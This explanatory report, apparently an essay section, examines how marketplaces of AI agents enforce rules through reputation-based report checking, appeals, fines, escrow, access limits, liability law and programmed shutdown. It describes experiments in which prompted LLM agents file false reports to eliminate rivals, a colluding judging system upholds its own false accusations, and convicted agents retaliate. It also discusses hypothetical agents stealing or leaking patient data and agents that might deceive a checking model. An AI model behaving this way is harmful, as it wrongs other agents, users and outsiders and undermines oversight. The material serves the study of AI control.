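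In a sample of transcripts, the model that judged violations flagged 55 per cent of fishing agents and 56 per cent of chatbot agents. Random reports would therefore have been about equally accurate in both settings, which makes luck a poor alternative explanation. The prompted bad agents behaved differently. Even those told only to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishing setting, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

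This suggests that a marketplace should look at who gains from a report. A rival seller's report deserves a closer check because a rival has a reason to accuse any seller, while a buyer that paid for a missing file has little reason to accuse the wrong one.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- *Naive* removes every agent that anyone reports.
- *Checked* asks a small language model to read the rules, the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of actions. It removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
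- *Backfire* adds a penalty to Checked. If the model rejects a report, the mechanism removes the reporter.
- *RepVote* gives each reporter a reputation and uses it to decide which reports to check.
- *EscRepVote* works like RepVote, but each further false report does more damage to the reporter's reputation.

In RepVote, a reporter with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has the reputation

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

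This is the beta rule with a more trusting start, so a new reporter begins with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. When that score reaches 2/3, the small model checks the target, and the mechanism updates the reputations of everyone who reported it and resets the score to zero. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but a reporter with a reputation of 0.4 needs another agent to report the target too, or must report it again in a later round.

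An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote counters this by counting the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose the data seller's rival makes one true report for every false one. The table also includes a simpler rule that counts every false report as 3.

| Rival's reports | RepVote | Every false report counts as 3 | EscRepVote |
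|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 true, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

If the rival continues, its reputation settles at 0.5 under RepVote and 0.25 under the simpler rule, but falls towards zero under EscRepVote. After 20 reports, the rival can still trigger a check under RepVote by reporting the data seller twice, but under EscRepVote it would have to do so ten times.

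The rival could try to protect its reputation by making more true reports. To make ten false reports and still score 2/3, it would need 20 true ones under RepVote and 330 under EscRepVote.

The same severity hurts honest reporters that sometimes make mistakes. A buyer with 90 correct reports and 10 mistaken ones would score 0.89 under RepVote but only 0.36 under EscRepVote, and the EscRepVote score would keep falling if the buyer kept making mistakes at that rate. A 15-round experiment is too short to show this problem. A marketplace that runs for years would need to give old mistakes less weight over time.

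### Which mechanism works best

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how much faster it removed agents that had broken a rule than agents that had not. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 means, roughly, that the mechanism removed rule-breakers twice as fast. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Setting and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
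|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
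| Chatbot, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

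No mechanism scores highest in every row. EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 rows, and its lowest score is 1.77. Backfire scores highest in five rows, all with bad agents whose prompts suggested abusing reports, and has some of the highest scores in the table. It also has the lowest score, 0.72, which means it removed agents that followed the rules faster than it removed agents that broke them.

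Backfire works well against agents that constantly file false reports, because their own reports get them removed. But it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie, and the small model sometimes rejects a correct report. A self-interested agent would then have good reason to keep quiet, since it may gain nothing from a correct report and could lose all its business if the model rejects it. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It only gives that agent less weight in future, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

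Small differences in the table may be due to chance. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the first row's setting with eight runs per setting, but 3.40 in a separate test with four.

The results also depend on GPT-5-mini's judgement of which agents had broken the rules, and therefore which reports were false. A stronger model agreed with it on 81 to 89 per cent of agents but found many violations that GPT-5-mini had missed, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. The chatbot prompt may also have encouraged abuse, because a single sentence told every agent to think about improving its ranking and about whether its last opponent deserved a report.

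Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the small model that checks reports. A rival that could deceive it would be more dangerous than any in the experiment, because the model could then confirm the rival's false reports and improve its reputation. The experiment also did not let new agents join, so a distrusted reporter could not start again under another name.

A dishonest judge can also turn the penalty against honest agents. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all using a Grok model and divided among three organisations. In some runs, a cheating organisation hosted the system that ruled on reports. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its agents. The other agents went on filing reports and never proposed removing the cheating organisation's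 agents. When each organisation independently checked a shared, signed record, the same tricks produced no false convictions in ten runs. The researchers designed this record system themselves, and the agents had no means of attacking it.

### Notice, appeal and a way back

Even a good mechanism will sometimes penalise an honest agent, which then needs a way to correct the mistake. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, a removed agent could not reply or return, and nobody learned who had reported whom.

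An agent has to know about an accusation before it can answer it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of AI agent systems, found that ways to challenge an agent's actions were rare. It points out that people affected by an action cannot find the right process without notice of the action and a reference number. An accused agent may keep no memory between tasks, so the notice should also reach its owner. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, lets agents and their operators look up any sanction against them and notifies the operator when sanctions become more serious.

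A notice useful to the data seller would identify the order, the rule and the evidence. But this would also reveal which buyer complained, and an offender may retaliate. In another of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments, agents convicted on a report committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them. One agent, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict, committed about 90 per cent of all crimes in that experiment, so the count of 61 is weak evidence of how typical agents behave.

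eBay dealt with retaliation by hiding the critic, but a seller cannot prove that it delivered a file without knowing which file is in dispute. The marketplace could name the order and stop sellers from rating buyers. Little would be lost, because these buyers pay in advance. The seller could still refuse to serve that buyer again.

The seller also needs someone other than the original judge to hear its appeal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel valuable deals, but notes that these measures work only at human speed. A seller with 30 sales a month would lose $60 in profit if the marketplace suspended it during a month-long appeal. For a single disputed order, it would be fairer for the marketplace to hold the $10 and let the seller keep trading, with a limit on its outstanding orders.

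Fees can discourage false complaints before they reach an appeal. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a market of 18 agents with a complaints court, where filing costs 1 unit. A successful complainant receives 3, and an unsuccessful one pays a further 2. An agent with probability p of winning has an expected gain of 3p − 1 − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. The fees therefore also discourage honest victims with weak evidence. They are less effective against a rival that would gain the accused seller's customers, because even a small chance of winning might then justify the risk.

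An agent that did break a rule also needs a way to regain the trust of others, or it has no reason to behave well afterwards. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), other agents restrict their dealings with an offender only after someone has verified the breach. The restrictions are proportionate to the breach and end once the offender has made amends. *Deliberative Curation* quarantines an agent with a software fault instead of punishing it immediately, and the operator can repair the agent and put it back to work. Milder penalties reduce the harm of a wrong decision, but Ye and Steinhardt note that they also weaken the deterrent.

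If the marketplace clears the data seller on appeal, it should reopen the seller's account, return the deposit, delete the false complaint from the seller's record and tell the buyers who saw the complaint that it was false. If it only reopens the account, the buyers' software will go on avoiding an honest seller.

Cheats can exploit a reinstatement process that requires the accuser's consent. eBay used to delete a negative rating if both traders agreed. This gave a seller another reason to retaliate with a negative rating of its own, which it could then offer to withdraw in exchange. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found in laboratory markets that such an option escalated conflicts, distorted ratings and reduced trust. A marketplace would do better to reinstate the data seller when it proves delivery or refunds the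 buyer, even if the buyer won't withdraw the complaint.

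## Which rules need more than the loss of future dealings?

Even if buyers never blame an honest seller and no cheat can change its name, some breaches will be profitable. Suppose a buyer gives the data seller a login to its online storage so the seller can deliver files there. The storage also holds an unpublished data set that a competitor would buy for $1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the seller's future dealings are worth $18. Copying the data set and selling it would leave the seller $982 better off, even if everyone found out and nobody ever dealt with it again.

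Noriega and colleagues observe that traders can manage without a third party to enforce their agreements, but do so less often as the stakes rise. Traders may also need a third party for other reasons.

### Where the threat is too weak

To deter the theft, the seller's future dealings would have to be worth $1,000, or 500 honest sales in today's money. That requires a discount factor of at least 0.998. Even if the owner valued later profits as highly as today's, the seller's chance of closing after each sale would have to be less than 0.2 per cent. Better detection would not help, because the calculation already assumes that buyers detect every theft.

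Exclusion can also be too weak when the gain is small but nobody can undo the harm. Suppose the buyer is a clinic, and the seller could earn $5 by selling a list of patients it finds in the storage. The prospect of losing $18 of future trade is enough to deter a seller that plans to stay in business, but a careless seller may still leak the list, and one that is about to close may sell it. A buyer can afford to lose a few $10 files while it learns which sellers are reliable, but a single leak exposes the patients permanently. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* therefore favors prevention over cleaning up afterwards, but notes that protection costs money in advance and that people tend to act too late.

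The patients also have no business to withdraw, because they never bought anything from the seller. They depend on the clinic to discover the leak and care about it. The seller's other customers may not object, and those who wanted the list will be pleased.

A buyer may also have only one data seller to buy from. If a $10 file is worth $15 to the buyer, the buyer gains on average as long as more than two thirds of its orders arrive, so the seller can cheat on almost a third of them and keep the customer. The buyer could threaten to leave after the first missing file, but it would lose by carrying out the threat, and the seller knows this.

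### Owners that cannot pay

A court could order the seller's owner to pay for the harm, but the order achieves little if the owner has no money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how this changes behaviour before any harm occurs. An owner with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

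If x is the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the owner's assets, society does best when the owner minimises x + p(x)h. The owner instead minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Suppose a leak of the patient list would do $10,000 of harm, and $50 worth of extra checking would reduce the chance of a leak from 2 to 1 per cent. The checks prevent $100 of expected harm, so they are worth doing. But if the owner has to pay for every leak and has only $1,000, the checks save it just $10 in expected payments, so it will skip them. It will do the checks only if it has at least $5,000. If it has to pay only when it was negligent, $2,500 is enough, because an owner that does the checks then owes nothing for a leak.

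An owner who could cause more harm than it can pay for also has little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell calculates that someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay.

The state can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm, so their expected liability is only $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, so they take more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead. Insurance also encourages care if the insurer can observe the person's precautions and charge less for them. If it can't, the insured person has less to lose and may take less care than they would without insurance. An insurer of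 software agents would therefore probably want to see their code and logs.

Another remedy is to admit only owners with a minimum level of assets. This keeps out those with the weakest reasons to be careful, but it also excludes some whose work would be worth more than the expected harm, so Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who cannot pay from those who cannot be found. Giving an agent a fixed identity makes its owner easier to find but no more able to pay.

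### Escrow and limits on access

Under escrow, the seller gets the $10 only when the file arrives, so it has a reason to deliver even on its last sale or to a buyer with no other supplier. Holding $10 for a day costs about a seventh of a cent at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The bigger problem is that somebody has to judge whether the file is good, and a dishonest buyer may deny receiving a file that it has already copied.

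Escrow doesn't protect against the $1,000 theft, because that money never passes through the marketplace. A stake could deter it, but the seller would have to deposit about $982. At 5 per cent interest, the deposit would cost the seller $49 a year, its profit on about 25 sales.

Giving the seller a login that opens only an empty delivery folder would be cheaper for the buyer. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of regulators, recommends this approach. According to *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, agents should receive data on a need-to-know basis, as employees do, because excessive permissions let an attacker gain more.

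Limits on access and spending can also make the threat of lost business effective again. If the seller can never take more than $18 at once, the threat of losing future dealings is enough to deter it. The limit has to apply to all its customers together, since the seller could use every customer's login on the same day. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* also suggests limiting how fast artificial agents act, so that they do not outpace the people they work for.

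Such limits make the agent less useful. An agent that may spend only $18 has to ask permission for a $200 purchase, and one that cannot read a folder cannot notice that a file in it is out of date. Some jobs also require dangerous access. An agent that backs up the clinic's records, for example, has to be able to read them.

### Fines that adjust to the agents

A marketplace that holds deposits can also fine sellers, but the right amount may be unclear. If the fines are too small, sellers will pay them and carry on as before, and if they are too large, honest sellers may stay away for fear of making a mistake. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, have the system set the fines by trial and error.

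Each obligation in a contract starts with a fine of zero. After every round, the system raises the fine by 0.1 if there were too many violations, and otherwise lowers it by 0.01. With N agents in the system, of whom x had to decide whether to meet the obligation in that round, it tolerates

0.2N/(1 + e^(−5x/N)) − 0.1N

violations. In a population of 10,000, this is 25 violations if 100 agents faced the obligation and 987 if all of them did. The system therefore accepts a violation rate of up to about a quarter when few agents are involved, and about a tenth when all are.

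The simulated agents differ in two traits, which the researchers set at random. One is the highest fine an agent will risk when it signs a contract, and the other is how much it will give up to keep its word. An obligation costs 10 to meet. For agents that simply compare this cost with the fine, the researchers' decision rules imply the following trade-off:

| Fine | Agents that refuse to sign | Violations among those that sign |
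|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 8.9 | 47% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira ran the system with 10,000 agents for 1,000 rounds, varying the contract structure and how agents planned ahead. In each case they report, the fines settled at about the lowest level that kept violations within the limit. When agents looked ahead through the whole contract, fines for the original breach eventually became unnecessary, because there were high fines for ignoring the duties that follow a breach, such as paying a refund.

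These results depend on favourable conditions. The system detected every violation at no cost, the population never changed, and agents could not escape a fine because the institution controlled their deposits. Higher fines also require larger deposits, which some agents cannot afford. Above all, the system reacts only after it detects many breaches. This is acceptable for late files, but a marketplace can't wait for a tenth of its sellers to leak patient lists before it raises the fine.

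### Who is legally liable in 2026

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, notes that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages, or appear in court. It expects courts to look instead for a responsible person or company, through agency law, product liability, contracts or statutes.

The law is clearest when a company's agent deals with the company's own customers. Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check them. In the United States, a program's action can bind its owner to a contract if the action is "legally attributable" to the owner, but Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability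 for AI agents* (2026) points out that the statute leaves courts to decide when it is.

People outside the deal, such as the clinic's patients, are in a weaker position. A contract between the clinic and the seller may give them no rights, so they would usually have to sue for negligence. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, they may find it hard to prove that someone was careless, that this caused the loss and that the loss was foreseeable. They may also struggle to identify who was responsible if several agents handled the list. The DRCF raises this difficulty in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin.

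A revised European directive will help some victims. It subjects AI systems to strict liability, so claimants need not prove carelessness, and it eases the burden of proof, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue, and that Congress is drafting bills. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the gaps in the law especially serious for the companies that develop the models.

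If the seller's owner has only $1,000, it matters a great deal whether the developer of the seller's model is liable, since the developer may have billions. Shavell's analysis suggests that making another party liable reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets and can control the offender. A developer can train its model not to steal, but it has little control over an owner who retrains the model or tells it to steal.

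Lawsuits cannot compensate for some harms, including human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Liability also does little to restrain governments. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) explains that the law often shields them from being sued, and that officials respond more to political than to financial pressure.

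### Agents that return to a safe state

For safety-critical goals, Burgess trusts only convergence. In this design, CFEngine's agents keep returning to a desired state. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* also calls for programmed death, which Burgess compares to how living cells destroy themselves.

More precisely, convergence means that a repair brings the system to the desired state from wherever it starts, and changes nothing if the system is already there. If q is any starting state, q* the desired one and π the repair, then

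π(q) = q* and π(q*) = q*

An agent can therefore run the repair any number of times without working out what went wrong. For example, once a minute the data seller's program could delete every login it no longer needs. Burgess considers it risky to rely on logical rules alone, because they work only in simple situations where a designer can list the possibilities. Programmed death would go further. For instance, the program could shut down unless its owner renewed its permission every day.

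This is a sensible approach to harms that develop slowly or that the agent can reverse. But no repair can make a leaked patient list secret again, so the desired state has to exclude the access that makes a leak possible. Shutting down can also do harm if people depend on the agent, for example to control a hospital's cold store. And in an open system, the owner has to be willing to build in these safeguards. A marketplace could require proof of them before it admits an agent to dangerous work, or impose its own controls, such as logins that expire every day.

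### When an agent should break the rule

Stronger backing also makes it harder to break a rule for a good reason. Suppose the data seller finds patients' names in a file it has promised to deliver, and withholds the file. An automatic fine would punish it for doing the right thing. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of deliberate violation and propose a different response to each.

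| Kind of disobedience | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds to save time and hopes nobody notices | Punish it, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | A driverless taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Record the breach but waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images that help people to check for breast cancer | Punish it, but log it as a signal that the rule may need reform |
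| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Punish it, and ignore it when considering reforms to the rule |

Protesters and trolls both break the rule openly and accept the punishment. An agent counts as a protester only if it explains why the rule should change and the institution finds that explanation relevant and consistent with the evidence. A troll gives no reason and wants the punishment itself. Slavkovik and colleagues treat any other deliberate breach as a direct violation, even if the agent offers an excuse that fails the check. Trolling may still show that a penalty needs to change, since a fine cannot deter an owner who enjoys paying it.

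Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and it assumes that the institution makes no mistakes. It also leaves out whistleblowers, who may need to stay anonymous. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so the marketplace would have to check the facts, for example by looking for patients' names in the file. The size of the penalty also matters, because a seller that would lose a $982 deposit by protesting will probably keep quiet about a bad rule. Where separate buyers enforce a rule by leaving, no institution can waive the penalty or record the protest, so each buyer has to decide for itself whether the seller had a good reason.

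### Matching the backing to the rule

| Kind of rule | Suitable backing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small, repeated duties to customers who can go elsewhere | Loss of future dealings | Buyers bear some losses before they learn whom to avoid |
| Delivery in a one-off sale or by a sole supplier | Escrow | Somebody has to judge the goods |
| Frequent breaches that are easy to detect | Fines that adjust, taken from a deposit | Some honest sellers can't afford the deposit |
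| Bans on thefts worth more than future trade | Limits on access and spending, with a stake for the remaining risk | Agents can do less |
| Duties to outsiders | Legal liability of owners and developers, with compulsory insurance | Cases are slow and hard to prove |
| Bans on harm that nobody can undo or pay for | Blocked access, convergence to a safe state and programmed shutdown | Agents may stop when people need them |
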